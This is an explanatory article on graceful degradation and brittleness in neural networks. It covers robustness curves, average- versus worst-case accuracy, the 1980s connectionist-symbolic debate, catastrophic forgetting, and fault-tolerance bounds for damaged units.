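# Graceful degradation and brittleness in neural networks, and what they mean for trustworthy AI

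## What it means to fail gracefully or abruptly

Graceful degradation is a gradual loss of performance as a system suffers more damage or its input becomes more disordered. Brittleness is a sharp loss of performance after a small disturbance or a small step outside the conditions the system was built for. Both terms are used throughout engineering, and both figure in a long argument about artificial intelligence. That argument took its present form in 1986, when researchers known as connectionists claimed that artificial neural networks degrade gracefully where conventional programs break down. Today's image classifiers and language models are neural networks, so the claim now covers much of the AI in daily use.

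This difference matters for trustworthiness because a system that degrades gradually gives its users some warning and some room for error, while a brittle one can go from reliable to useless without either. If someone stands to gain from a wrong answer, a good record under ordinary conditions is also weak evidence of how the system will perform under conditions that person sets up.

### Rules and weights

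Symbolic AI systems apply explicit rules to structured symbols. A much-cited example is MYCIN, which researchers at Stanford University built in the 1970s to advise doctors on bacterial infections. One of its rules identifies an organism as a bacteroides, with a confidence of 0.6, if it has a negative Gram stain (a laboratory dye test), is shaped like a rod, and can live without oxygen. If any of these conditions is false, the rule yields no conclusion.

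The figure of 0.6 shows that a symbolic program can work with degrees of certainty, and other rules may still point to the same organism when this one does not apply. MYCIN was brittle when a case fell outside what its rules covered. McCarthy (1996) gives the example of a patient with cholera, for whom MYCIN recommends only two weeks of tetracycline. This would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die of the disease long before then. McCarthy grants that a doctor would know to treat the diarrhoea too, but nothing in the program's output indicates that the case is outside what its rules cover.

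Non-symbolic (or connectionist) AI covers systems whose knowledge lies in learned numerical connection strengths. An image classifier that tells cats from dogs and other animals will do as an example. The network consists of many simple *units*, each of which holds a number, its activation. Developers arrange the units in *layers*: an input layer with the brightness of each pixel, one or more hidden layers, and an output layer with one unit for each class. A connection between two units has a *weight*, positive or negative. Each unit adds up the activations that reach it, each multiplied by its weight, and passes the sum through a fixed function $f$:

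$$a_j = f\Big(\sum_i w_{ji}\,a_i + b_j\Big)$$

Here $w_{ji}$ is the weight from unit $i$ to unit $j$, and $b_j$ is a constant, also learned in training. A common choice of $f$ replaces negative sums with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.

An algorithm sets a neural network's weights during training. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* describes the usual procedure. The weights start at random values, and the network receives examples with known answers. After each output is compared with the right answer, the algorithm moves every weight slightly in the direction that would have brought the output closer to that answer. This is generally called *gradient descent*. A loss function $L$ measures the error, and each step changes a weight $w$ to $w - \eta\,\partial L/\partial w$, where the small number $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Training may take hundreds of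 thousands of rounds. The trained network contains no written rule, such as one about whiskers, that a person could look up and correct.

The numbers at the output layer are the *class scores*, and the classifier's answer is the class with the highest score. The *margin* is the difference between the two highest scores. Suppose a photograph of a cat gets 4.1 for "cat", 2.6 for "dog" and less for everything else, so the margin is 1.5. If a disturbance lowers the cat score by 0.5 and raises the dog score by 0.5, the margin shrinks to 0.5 and the answer is still "cat". A second disturbance of the same size brings the scores to 3.1 and 3.6, and the answer changes to "dog".

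The answer therefore changes abruptly even when the scores change gradually, so failure on any single image is abrupt, in a neural network as much as in a rule-based program. A gradual decline can appear only over many images, because their margins vary and a growing disturbance changes the answers with narrow margins first. If nearly all the margins had the same width, a steadily growing disturbance would change the answers nearly all at once.

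### Performance as a curve

Both terms can be defined exactly by the shape of a "robustness curve", which plots a system's performance against the size of a disturbance. Brown, Curtis and Goodwin (2021), in *Principles for Evaluation of AI/ML Model Performance and Robustness*, advised evaluators at the US Department of Defense to draw this curve. A system degrades gracefully if the curve slopes down gently, and it is brittle if the curve drops steeply at small disturbances. Senysh and Bychkov (2025), in *Functional Stability of Software-Hardware Neural Network Implementation*, use "graceful degradation" in the same sense for hardware, where the disturbance is the number of failed units.

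Whether a failure counts as graceful or abrupt is partly a matter of judgement, because there is no agreed slope that separates the two and the shape of the curve depends on how one measures the size of the disturbance. The natural measure for a rotated image is the angle. For altered pixels, it may be the total change over the whole image or the largest change to any one pixel, and two disturbances that are equal on one of these measures can differ greatly on the other.

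Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, point out that a classifier that degrades more gracefully may still make more mistakes. Suppose one classifier errs on 40% of clean images and 45% of blurred ones, while another errs on 10% and 35%. The first degrades much less, but most users would still prefer the second. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore compute two scores, one for total error on corrupted images and one for the increase over the error on clean images. Brown and colleagues lean towards favouring graceful degradation, and would accept somewhat more error on undisturbed data from a model that stays above the required level of performance for longer. That makes sense only if the evaluator expects disturbed data in the field.

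### Average case and worst case

A curve of this kind still hides a choice. There are very many disturbances of any given size, and somebody has to decide which of them count. The *average-case* curve shows performance over disturbances drawn at random. The *worst-case* curve shows performance when each input meets the most harmful disturbance of that size. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, write the two as average and maximum losses over the same set of disturbances. In terms of accuracy, with $\Delta_s$ for the set of all disturbances up to size $s$ and $f(x)$ for the classifier's answer to an input $x$ whose right answer is $y$, they become

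$$A_{\text{average}}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\Pr_{\delta\in\Delta_s}\big(f(x+\delta)=y\big)\Big]$$

$$A_{\text{worst}}(s) = \Pr_{(x,y)}\big(f(x+\delta)=y \ \text{ for every } \delta\in\Delta_s\big)$$

The worst-case curve can never lie above the average-case curve. It can lie a long way below, as in this invented classifier:

| Size of disturbance | Correct, average case | Correct, worst case |
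|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 95% |
| 1 | 94% | 60% |
| 2 | 92% | 20% |
| 3 | 89% | 3% |
| 4 | 85% | 0% |

This system would degrade gracefully in a test with random noise but prove brittle in a search for harmful disturbances, and both results would be right. The row for size 2 shows how this can happen if there are 100 test images. The classifier gets five wrong from the start. On 20 images, no disturbance of size 2 changes the correct answer. On the remaining 75, only 4% of the possible disturbances change it. Average accuracy under random noise is then 20 + (75 × 0.96) = 92 out of 100. But an attacker needs only one disturbance per image and can find one for each of the 75, which reduces accuracy to 20 out of 100.

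Real classifiers show the same split. Robey and colleagues used ordinary training to build a classifier for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, and tested it with disturbances that changed each pixel value by at most 8/255 of its range. The network was right on 94.38% of clean images, 91.31% of randomly disturbed images and 1.25% of images under attack. For 79% of the images, it still answered correctly under at least 99% of random disturbances. Almost every image therefore had some harmful disturbance within this limit, but for most images such disturbances were rare.

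In a later benchmark, *PRBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) added the rest of the curve by drawing 100 random disturbances for each test image at four sizes and separately running AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks. Three of their CIFAR-10 networks appear below. ResNet-18 is a fairly small network of an older design, and ViT-Large is a much bigger transformer.

| Network | Correct, clean | Noise 0.03 | Noise 0.08 | Noise 0.10 | Noise 0.12 | Correct, under attack |
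|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ordinary training | 94.85% | 97.64% | 76.19% | 61.65% | 47.07% | 0.0% |
| ViT-Large, ordinary training | 98.46% | 99.3% | 95.23% | 92.13% | 88.07% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-18, trained on attacked images | 83.83% | 99.63% | 97.89% | 96.59% | 94.85% | 46.34% |

The noise columns cover only images that the network classified correctly without noise, so some of their figures exceed the clean accuracy. The attack column covers all images.

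ResNet-18 with ordinary training appears to degrade gracefully at the smallest noise level, but much less so at the largest, where it loses more than half of its correct answers. ViT-Large's average accuracy declines gently, as in the invented example, though it was first trained on other images, so its size may not be the reason. Both models score zero under attack, so improving the average case can leave the worst case unchanged. Training on attacked images improves both the average and worst cases but lowers accuracy on clean images by 11 percentage points. The resulting 46.34% accuracy under attack is best read as an upper limit, since an attack can miss harmful disturbances that exist.

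Researchers disagree about whether the average-case or the worst-case curve matters more. Zhang and colleagues consider the average case arguably more relevant in practice, because many applications need only keep the risk of error below some acceptable level. Robey and colleagues object that training against the worst case sacrifices ordinary accuracy for the sake of rare events. Brown and colleagues want evaluators to report both curves, even when an attack seems unlikely, because the worst case may uncover weaknesses that random tests miss. The choice depends largely on where the disturbance comes from. For a camera in fog, the average case is the better guide, provided that the random disturbances in the test resemble fog. An attacker, however, will search for the pattern of pixels that makes the network mistake a cat for a dog, so the rarity of harmful disturbances offers little protection.

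Fawzi (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, analysed a "semi-random" regime between random and worst-case disturbances, in which the search for the worst disturbance is only partly free. The paper derived bounds that move from the random case to the worst case as that freedom grows. Many real attackers probably fall within this range, with control over some but not all of an input.

### Where the disturbance enters

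Disturbances can reach a neural network at three places, and at each of them the disturbance may be random or chosen.

Disturbances can affect a neural network's parts, its inputs or its training data. The parts are its units and weights. A memory chip may fail and turn some weights to zero, or an experimenter may remove the most important units. Unintentional disturbances to the inputs include sensor noise, blur, bad weather and distribution shift, which is a difference between the data developers used to train the system and the data it meets in use. An adversarial input is one that someone has deliberately selected or altered to cause an error. Training data can contain honest labeling mistakes or examples that an attacker has planted.

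The horizontal axis depends on where the damage occurs. It shows the share of units lost for damage to the network's parts, the size of the change for damage to an input, and the share of corrupted examples for damage to the training data. Damage to parts or inputs can be tested on a single trained network, but each level of corruption in the training data requires training a new one, so each point on that curve comes from a different network.

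Evidence that a network tolerates faults in one place, such as its internal units, does not establish that it tolerates them in another, such as its inputs. *Adversarial Examples as an Input-Fault Tolerance Problem* (2018) argues that modern networks may have some built-in tolerance to internal faults but have yet to show convincing tolerance to faulty inputs. For example, a network could lose a tenth of its units with little harm and still misclassify a photograph after a change too small for a person to notice.

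Kulakov, Zwoliński and Reeve (2015), in *Fault Tolerance in Distributed Neural Computing*, complain that the literature on network reliability uses its key terms inconsistently, and they distinguish three properties. *Fault tolerance* means that a network still meets its full specification when some of its parts fail. *Graceful degradation* means that performance may fall, as long as it falls in a controlled way and stays acceptable. *Robustness* means that a network whose parts are sound tolerates noisy input, though other writers, including Brown and colleagues, use the term more broadly. Kulakov and colleagues also distinguish faults that occur during training from faults in a finished network, because identical faults are likely to have different effects in the two phases.

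A system can be fault tolerant without degrading gracefully, or the reverse. Engineers often protect a critical computer by running three copies and taking a majority vote. If one copy fails, the output stays exactly right, which is fault tolerance in the strict sense. But if two copies fail in the same way, the wrong answer wins the vote, so the system fails abruptly. A network that loses half a percentage point of accuracy for every 1% of its units lost degrades gracefully, but it violates any specification that requires full accuracy after even one unit is lost.

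Abrupt failure is also hard to measure. Kulakov and colleagues warn that a network may perform adequately under a limited number of faults and then, past some threshold, decline abruptly or even fail totally. A test that stops before the threshold will show only a gradual decline.

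## The connectionist claim and the symbolic reply

The connectionist claim of 1986 grew partly out of a question about memory. In *The Appeal of Parallel Distributed Processing*, McClelland, Rumelhart and Hinton observed that people can recall something from nearly any of its attributes. A conventional program can do much the same with an index that lists all the memories under each attribute. To find a bookie in his thirties, the program looks for entries that appear on both lists.

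An index works as long as every cue is correct. If one cue is wrong, the right entry is missing from one of the lists, and the search returns nothing or the wrong person. The program could drop some cues and try again, but it has no means of identifying which ones to drop, and McClelland and colleagues warn that the number of combinations grows very quickly. With 20 cues, for example, there are 1,140 ways to drop three.

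### The Jets and Sharks network

Their alternative is a small network that McClelland first simulated in 1981. It holds facts about 27 members of two imaginary gangs, the Jets and the Sharks. Each property, such as "Jet", "in his 20s" or "burglar", has its own unit, and so does each name. Each man also has an *instance unit*, which is linked to the units for his properties by excitatory connections (positive weights) running in both directions. Inhibitory connections (negative weights) run between units for mutually exclusive properties, such as "single" and "married". The 27 instance units also inhibit one another.

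A user retrieves a name by switching on the units for some known properties. These pass activation to the instance unit of every man who has any of those properties, so the unit for a man who matches three cues receives more than the unit for a man who matches two. The most active instance unit suppresses the other instance units and activates the rest of its own properties, including the name. For example, Ken is the only Shark in his 20s, so the cues "Shark" and "20s" are enough to retrieve his name and other properties.

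Now suppose the user wants Art, a single Jet in his 40s who works as a pusher. The table counts how many cues each man matches. The count simplifies the network by leaving out education and the slight influence of partly active neighbours.

| Cues | Wrong cues | Matches for Art | Matches for nearest rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jet, 40s, single, pusher | 0 | 4 | 3 (Clyde, Fred, Gene, Ralph) |
| Jet, 40s, divorced, pusher | 1 | 3 | 2 (eight men) |
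| Jet, 20s, divorced, pusher | 2 | 2 | 3 (Jim, Greg, George, Fred, Gene) |

No gang member fits all four cues in the middle row, so an index would return nothing. The network should still return Art, because he remains the best match. His lead is as large as before because Clyde, Fred, Gene and Ralph are also single, so the false "divorced" removes one match from each of them as well as from him. With the second wrong cue, five other members match more cues than Art does.

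McClelland and colleagues state this limit themselves. They write that errors in the cues are harmless "unless they make the probe point to the wrong memory", where the probe is the whole set of cues.

That exception is larger than it may sound. Of the seven ways to get exactly one of Art's four cues wrong, only "divorced" leaves him as the clear best match. "Shark", "married" and "burglar" each produce a tie with another man. "20s", "30s" and "bookie" each make someone else a better match; for example, "a single Jet pusher in his 20s" describes both Fred and Gene perfectly. The outcome therefore depends on which cue is wrong and who else is in the memory, as well as on the number of errors. Longer descriptions would make the network safer against random mistakes, because several random errors seldom all point to the same rival. They would offer less protection against someone who chooses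 the errors. Adversarial inputs, discussed in a later section, are designed to meet the 1986 condition for failure.

This tolerance probably doesn't require a network, either. A conventional program could go through the 27 records one at a time, count the matches and return the record with the most. It would succeed and fail in exactly the cases shown in the table. McClelland and colleagues' general objection to serial processing is mostly that each additional constraint slows a serial machine down, whereas people get faster when they have more to go on. That was a serious objection in 1986, but a slow best-match search degrades just as gracefully as a fast one.

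The network can also fill gaps in what it stores. McClelland and colleagues simulated a case in which it had no record of Lance's occupation. Retrieving Lance partly activated the men most similar to him, who were all burglars, and together they activated "burglar" for Lance. This was correct, though McClelland and colleagues grant that it could have been wrong. An index would have left the occupation blank. A user who sees only the most active occupation cannot tell whether the network had stored it or inferred it from similar men.

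### Spreading a memory over many connections

The Jets and Sharks network tolerates some bad cues but handles damage poorly. If Art's instance unit fails, the network can no longer retrieve him, because nothing else links his properties. McClelland and colleagues treated the model as a step toward *distributed* storage, in which no unit is reserved for a single memory.

Their example of distributed storage is a *pattern associator* with four units for the sight of an object and four for its smell. The sight of a rose is a pattern $a$ of +1s and −1s over the sight units, and its smell is another such pattern $b$ over the smell units. The weight from sight unit $i$ to smell unit $j$ is a quarter of the product of their values:

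$$w_{ji} = \tfrac{1}{4}\,b_j\,a_i$$

When the network receives some sight pattern $a'$, each smell unit adds up its weighted inputs, which gives

$$\sum_i w_{ji}\,a'_i = b_j\cdot\frac{a\cdot a'}{4}$$

Here $a\cdot a'$ is the number of sight units that agree with the stored rose minus the number that disagree. A complete rose scores 4, so the network reproduces the smell at full strength. If one sight unit goes silent, the score is 3, and every smell unit keeps the right sign at 75% of its strength. One wrong sign reduces the strength to 50%, and two reduce it to zero. With three wrong signs, the network produces the smell of the rose with every sign reversed.

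For $n$ sight units with $k$ wrong signs, the strength is $1 - 2k/n$, so ten wrong signs among 1,000 units would reduce it by only 2%. Because the memory is distributed across many connections, losing any one sight unit or a few scattered connections weakens it slightly without deleting it, although losing a smell unit removes that unit's part of the answer. McClelland and colleagues conclude that the model degrades gracefully under both bad input and damage.

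The same 16 connections can hold a second pair, such as the sight and smell of a steak, if one adds the two sets of weights. McClelland and colleagues chose sight patterns that agree on two units and disagree on two. The score $a\cdot a'$ between rose and steak is therefore zero, so neither memory disturbs the other as long as the input is perfect. But the network now tolerates errors less well. One wrong sign in the rose's sight pattern produces half of the rose's smell mixed with half of the steak's (or its reverse), and the two cancel completely on some of the smell units. How gracefully such a network degrades therefore depends on how much it already stores.

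### Brittle rules

In the same year, the computer scientist John Holland argued in *Escaping Brittleness* that expert systems, rule-based programs such as MYCIN, worked well only in a narrow field, and that people had to step in when conditions moved even slightly outside it. He proposed keeping the rules but adding general-purpose learning, so that a symbolic program could escape brittleness by revising its rules from experience. Frey and Slate, who built a similar system, describe the basic design as a list of condition-action rules that all apply in parallel to messages about which features are present in the environment.

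According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many connectionists went further and wanted to eliminate symbolic processing from the study of the mind, partly because they thought symbolic theories explain graceful degradation poorly. Others, whom the encyclopedia calls implementational connectionists, think the brain is a neural network that runs a symbolic processor.

### Fodor and Pylyshyn's reply

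In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn answered for the symbolic side. The dispute was about the human mind, but most of their points apply equally to machines. They separate the cognitive level, where a system's states represent things in the world, from the implementation level, the physical machinery that carries those states.

They argue that resistance to damage is a property of the implementation. A symbolic program can survive local damage if its memory spreads each item over a wide physical area, as some optical storage does, and this requires no change to the program. The same reasoning counts against the connectionists, because the units in a model are mathematical objects, and distributing a memory over many of them protects it only if those units occupy different physical places.

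This seems right about hardware faults. Connectionists nearly always simulated their networks on ordinary digital computers, where one fault in the processor could stop every unit at once. Running a rule-based program on three computers and taking a majority vote can protect it from a fault in one of them. But the argument does not cover errors in the information itself, such as a false report that Art is divorced, because better hardware cannot correct them.

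For bad or incomplete input, Fodor and Pylyshyn answer instead that rules can apply by degree. A rule could become active in proportion to how nearly its conditions hold, and several rules could act together to determine the outcome. They note that practical expert systems already use continuous quantities to decide which rule to apply. For example, a graded version of MYCIN's rule for bacteroides might give a confidence of 0.4 instead of 0.6 when only two of its three conditions hold.

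The weakness of this answer is that somebody has to choose the 0.4. The three conditions may not be equally informative, and the right discount for a missing one may depend on which others hold, so a large program would need a great many such judgements. Grading also does little for a case that no rule comes close to matching. If MYCIN had no rule that dealt with a cholera patient's diarrhoea, grading its rules would not have helped.

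Fodor and Pylyshyn concede that existing symbolic models had trouble degrading gracefully. They suspect that these models simply lacked the intelligence to cope when their limited stock of methods failed to apply. They see no reason in principle why a symbolic system could not fall back on more general methods, and they cite proposals by Newell and others for doing so. This is a fair reply to the claim that symbolic AI must be brittle, but it does not show that any symbolic system of the time had overcome the problem.

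Fodor and Pylyshyn then claim that the connectionist models of the day failed just as gracelessly. Their example is McClelland and Kawamoto (1986), whose network assigned roles such as agent and object to the words of a sentence. They say it failed "quite unnaturally" on incomplete information, but they give no figures. A single example can refute the claim that all networks degrade gracefully, but it cannot show that networks in general are no better than rule-based programs. The evidence on the other side was hardly stronger, since the 1986 demonstrations came from a list of 27 gang members and a network of eight units. Neither paper tested a network and a rule-based program under the same growing disturbance. The next section covers experiments that remove units from trained networks, which test the claim about damage more directly.

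Fodor and Pylyshyn's main objection to connectionism also bears on brittleness. A person who understands "John loves Mary" also understands "Mary loves John", but nothing in a network's design guarantees that if it can process one sentence, it can process the other. If such gaps exist, a very small change in the input can make a network fail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a test by Loula, Baroni and Lake (2018) of recurrent networks, an older type in which signals loop back to earlier units. These networks correctly interpreted the command "jump around right" although the phrase never appeared in training, but they did very poorly on commands longer or even shorter than those they had trained on. The encyclopedia also reports a strong counterargument, that symbolic programs can have the same gaps, depending on which rules their programmers write.

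### Smolensky's soft constraints

Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, rejected the view that valid networks merely implement symbolic programs. He agreed that a network can run such a program exactly, but he thought rules describe the more interesting networks only approximately, because their behaviour looks rule-governed under good conditions and departs from the rules under bad ones. He compared this to physics, where Newton's laws describe large objects well although the underlying system is quantum-mechanical.

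Smolensky treats each connection as a *soft constraint*. A positive weight from one unit to another means roughly that if the first is active, the second should be too, and a larger weight makes the constraint stronger. Unlike a hard rule, a soft constraint has no consequences on its own, because the others can always override it. The network settles on the state that best satisfies all the constraints together.

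His example is a model he built with Riley to answer questions about one simple electrical circuit, such as what happens to the voltages if a resistance increases. One group of units represents whether each quantity went up, went down or stayed the same. Another group, the "knowledge atoms", represents the combinations that the laws of physics allow. A *harmony function* measures how well any state of the network fits the question and the stored constraints. The network searches at random for the state with the highest harmony, gradually reducing the randomness.

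If the question is well posed and the search has unlimited time, the network always reaches the right answer, as if it contained Ohm's law. Under worse conditions, it violates as few constraints as it can. Given contradictory information, it does not deduce "just anything at all", as a system of strict logic can, and it still produces an answer when information is insufficient. Shorter searches make errors more likely but do not make the model useless. Smolensky stresses that all this comes "for free". Some symbolic modellers also softened their rules, but they had to add the machinery for each kind of softness by hand.

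This is probably the best reply to Fodor and Pylyshyn's point about rules that apply by degree. Smolensky accepts that symbolic systems can be made to degrade gracefully and claims only that networks do so more naturally. But the evidence is thin. He built the circuit knowledge into the model rather than having the model learn it, and his description gives no error rates for contradictory questions or short searches. He himself judged that a substantial empirical assessment of the connectionist approach was probably at least a decade away.

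A model that satisfies as many constraints as possible also raises a problem of trust, because it may answer an impossible question with currents and voltages that break Ohm's law. An engineer might prefer a program that stops and reports a contradiction. Rule-based programs can also be wrong without warning, as MYCIN was on cholera, but a system that always produces its best fit needs a separate measure of how good that fit is. The harmony value might serve as one if someone checks it.

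### When new training erases old learning

A much more damaging result for the connectionists came from experiments on learning. McCloskey and Cohen (1989) trained a network on 17 addition problems involving the number one, from 1 + 1 to 9 + 1 and from 1 + 2 to 1 + 9, until it answered all of them correctly. They then trained it on 17 problems involving the number two. After a single round of the new training, the network could no longer answer the old problems properly, and its output was often closer to a wrong number than to the right one. Performance collapsed even on 1 + 2 and 2 + 1, which were in both sets.

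In another experiment, McCloskey and Cohen gave the network two lists of paired items to learn, one after the other, modelled on an earlier study of human memory. After training on the second list, people still got 50% of the first list right, but the network got almost none right after the same amount of training. McCloskey and Cohen changed the number of hidden units, the size of the learning steps and the amount of practice on the first list, and they froze some of the weights, but nothing they tried solved the problem. Ratcliff (1990) found the same effect in small and large networks, and extra hidden units did not help. This abrupt loss of old learning is called *catastrophic interference* or *catastrophic forgetting*.

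A shortage of capacity cannot be the explanation, because the network learned both lists readily when McCloskey and Cohen mixed them together in training. The main cause seems to be the overlap between patterns in the hidden layer, and the pattern associator shows why overlap matters. Suppose a training step on a new pair adds $\eta\,b_j^{\text{new}}a_i^{\text{new}}$ to each weight, where $\eta$ is a small number. The network's response to an old input then changes by

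$$\eta\,b_j^{\text{new}}\,(a^{\text{new}}\cdot a^{\text{old}})$$

The change is zero if the two inputs have no overlap, but if they overlap heavily, each step pushes the old answer towards the new one. Distributed storage uses all the connections for each memory, which protects the memory against the loss of a few of them but also exposes it to new training. A lookup table has neither property. A new entry leaves the old ones intact, but the table cannot generalise to anything it does not contain.

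Later methods reduced the problem considerably. French (1991) proposed reducing the overlap by activating fewer hidden units for each input, which makes storage less distributed. *Rehearsal* mixes old examples into the new training. When the old examples are no longer available, the network can train on substitutes that a model generates. Robins introduced this idea in 1995 as *pseudo-rehearsal*, and it returned as *generative replay* once deep networks could produce convincing examples. Generative replay can prevent catastrophic forgetting effectively, but how well it works depends on the quality of the substitutes.

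Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2017) took a different route with *elastic weight consolidation*, which makes the most important weights harder to change. During training on a new task, the network minimises

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,\big(\theta_i - \theta_i^{\text{old}}\big)^2$$

Here $L_{\text{new}}$ is the error on the new task, $\theta_i$ is a weight, $\theta_i^{\text{old}}$ is its value after the old task, and $F_i$ estimates how much the old task depends on that weight. The constant $\lambda$ sets how strongly the loss penalizes changes to important weights. The network forgets the old task if $\lambda$ is too low and has trouble learning the new one if $\lambda$ is too high.

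## Damage to units and weights

Elastic weight consolidation works because a trained network depends on some of its weights far more than on others. How unevenly a network depends on its parts also largely determines how well it works after units or weights fail. It can lose many parts with little effect if it depends on them all about equally, but it may stop working if it relies on a few and loses those.

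### Why averaging protects an output

Suppose an output is the average of contributions from $n$ units, each between −1 and 1:

$$y = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i$$

A failed unit contributes zero, so if $k$ units fail, the output changes by at most $k/n$. With 1,000 units and 10 failures, it changes by at most 0.01, whichever ten fail. This protection depends on no unit having an outsized share of the output. If one unit supplies half the total, losing it halves the output.

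*The Probabilistic Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks in The Continuous Limit* (El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2019) compares a network whose $n$ units contribute equally to the output with one whose output depends on a single unit. If each unit fails at random with a small probability $p$, the variance of the error is about $p/n$ in the first network and about $p$ in the second, however many idle units the second has. With $p$ at 1% and 1,000 units, the evenly shared output falls from 1 to about 0.99, and typically varies by 0.003. The output that depends on one unit stays at 1 99% of the time and drops to zero the other 1%. The average loss is 1% in both cases, so the average alone doesn't show the difference.

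The same paper extends the $1/n$ result to networks with several layers, provided that failures are rare and independent and that neighbouring units in a layer do similar work. Failures in a damaged brain are often not independent, and the pattern of loss can matter as much as the amount. Lesions on both sides of a brain can be catastrophic where a lesion on one side has little effect, even when researchers control for the extent of the damage. Schapiro, McClelland and colleagues, in *Why Bilateral Damage Is Worse than Unilateral Damage to the Brain*, found the same difference in a distributed neural network. The share of units lost, which is usually plotted on the horizontal axis, is therefore an incomplete measure of this kind of damage.

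### A guarantee for the worst case

Random failures are the average case. For the worst case, El Mhamdi and Guerraoui (2017), in *When Neurons Fail*, asked how many units a network can lose if an adversary picks both the units and the input. They allow no retraining after the damage. For a network with one hidden layer, whose units have outputs between 0 and 1, the answer is

$$N_{\text{fail}} \le \frac{\varepsilon - \varepsilon'}{w_m}$$

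Here $\varepsilon$ is the largest error the user will accept, $\varepsilon'$ is the largest error of the undamaged network, and $w_m$ is the largest absolute weight from a hidden unit to the output. A unit that goes silent can change the output by no more than its own weight, so the bound is the spare accuracy, $\varepsilon - \varepsilon'$, divided by $w_m$. If $\varepsilon = 0.10$, $\varepsilon' = 0.05$ and $w_m = 0.005$, any ten units can fail. If one weight is 0.06, the guarantee drops to zero units.

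The numerator also shows that tolerance comes from spare accuracy. A network that only just meets its specification has none, so it isn't guaranteed to survive any loss. Tolerance requires "over-provisioning", which means having more units than the task needs. Developers can seldom calculate the minimum number, and they usually build networks with far more.

With several layers, an error in an early layer passes through all the later ones. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui call the largest possible effect on the output the *forward error propagation*:

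$$\text{Fep} = \sum_{l=1}^{L} C\,f_l\,W_{L+1}\prod_{j=l+1}^{L} K\,W_j\,(N_j-f_j)$$

The network has $L$ hidden layers, and layer $l$ has $N_l$ units, of which $f_l$ have failed. The largest absolute weight into layer $l$ is $W_l$, and layer $L+1$ is the output. The product runs over the hidden layers between the failed units and the output, and equals 1 if there are none. $K$ is the steepest slope of the function each unit applies to its summed input. $C$ is the largest value a failed unit can send. The network stays within the permitted error if Fep is below $\varepsilon - \varepsilon'$.

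The table applies the formula to an example network and shows the largest effect of one silent unit for two values of the maximum weight. The network has three hidden layers of 100 units and uses a standard S-shaped function, the sigmoid, for which $K$ is 0.25 and silencing a unit changes its output by at most $C = 1$.

| Layer of the silent unit | All weights at most 0.1 | All weights at most 0.02 |
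|---|---|---|
| Third (nearest the output) | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| Second | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| First | 0.625 | 0.005 |

Each extra layer multiplies the error by $K \times N \times W$. This factor is 0.25 × 100 × 0.1 = 2.5 with the larger weights, so the error grows toward the output, and 0.5 with the smaller weights, so the error shrinks. The bound is exponential in the number of remaining layers, so modest differences in the weights can determine whether a deep network has any guarantee.

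The constant $C$ separates two kinds of failure. A "crashed" unit sends nothing, so the harm is limited to the loss of what it used to contribute. A "Byzantine" unit, a term from distributed computing, can send any value. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui prove that without a limit on that value, no network can tolerate even one such unit. A Byzantine unit in the last layer, for example, can send a number large enough to swamp all the others.

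Worst-case guarantees of this kind take little computation because they need only the network's weights and layout. Direct testing quickly becomes infeasible as the number of possible combinations of failures grows. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2017), in *On The Robustness of a Neural Network*, point out that a chip with 150 units can lose 50 of them in about $2 \times 10^{40}$ ways. Testing every combination of up to five lost units in a digit classifier with 48 hidden units, on 60,000 images, took them about two months.

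But the guarantees are also pessimistic. In small random networks whose units replace negative sums with zero, El Mhamdi and colleagues found that the worst failure on the worst input did about 100 times as much harm as the worst failure averaged over inputs. They therefore derived an average-case version of the bound, which uses the mean absolute weight instead of the largest. A classifier may tolerate even more damage, because small changes in the scores don't change answers with wide margins.

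### Lesions in a network that reads

Psychologists damaged networks to explain *deep dyslexia*, a reading disorder in which patients with brain damage make mistakes of meaning, such as reading "river" as "ocean", and visual mistakes, such as reading "scandal" as "sandals". Their experiments produced some of the earliest detailed records of how a trained network fails as it loses parts.

In a preliminary study, Hinton and Sejnowski (1986) trained a network to produce the meanings of 20 short words through 20 intermediate units. When they removed a single intermediate unit, only 1.4% of the answers were wrong. The network degraded gracefully on average, but 59% of the wrong answers were the exact meaning of another word.

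Hinton and Shallice (1991) built a larger version, which *Deep dyslexia* (Plaut and Shallice, 1993) describes in detail. It learned 40 words of three or four letters. Twenty-eight letter units fed 40 intermediate units, which fed 68 units for features of meaning, such as "has legs" or "found on farms". Another 60 "clean-up" units exchanged signals with the meaning units and pulled a roughly correct pattern towards the pattern for the nearest known meaning, a stable pattern called an *attractor*. The Jets and Sharks network filled in missing properties in much the same way.

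After training, Hinton and Shallice removed random units or connections, or added random noise to the weights. They counted a response only if the resulting pattern was close to the meaning of some word and clearly closer to it than to any other, and otherwise recorded an omission. Removing 30% of the connections from the letter units to the intermediate units cut correct answers from 100% to 35.3%. Removing *all* the connections from the meaning units to the clean-up units did slightly less harm, leaving 40% correct.

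Much of the information survived even when the network gave no answer. After the damage to the clean-up pathway, 91.7% of the omitted words still produced a pattern closest to the right category, such as animals or foods, compared with 20% expected by chance. After the damage near the letters, 48.3% did.

The network made four types of error. For "cat", it might give "cot" (a visual error), "dog" (an error of meaning), "rat" (both) or "mug" (neither). With one exception, damage anywhere in the network produced the first three types more often than random guessing would. Visual errors were more common after damage near the letter input, and errors of meaning were more common after damage near the output.

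To test how much of this depended on one design, Plaut and Shallice trained five alternative networks and a copy of the original. They removed between 5% and 70% of the connections in one pathway at a time, and repeated each lesion 20 times with different randomly chosen connections. The mixture of error types appeared in nearly all the networks, but accuracy varied much more. When they removed 30% of the connections in a pathway leading directly from letters to meaning, between 8.4% and 50.1% of answers stayed correct, depending on the network and the pathway. For pathways involved in clean-up, the range was 25.9% to 96.0%.

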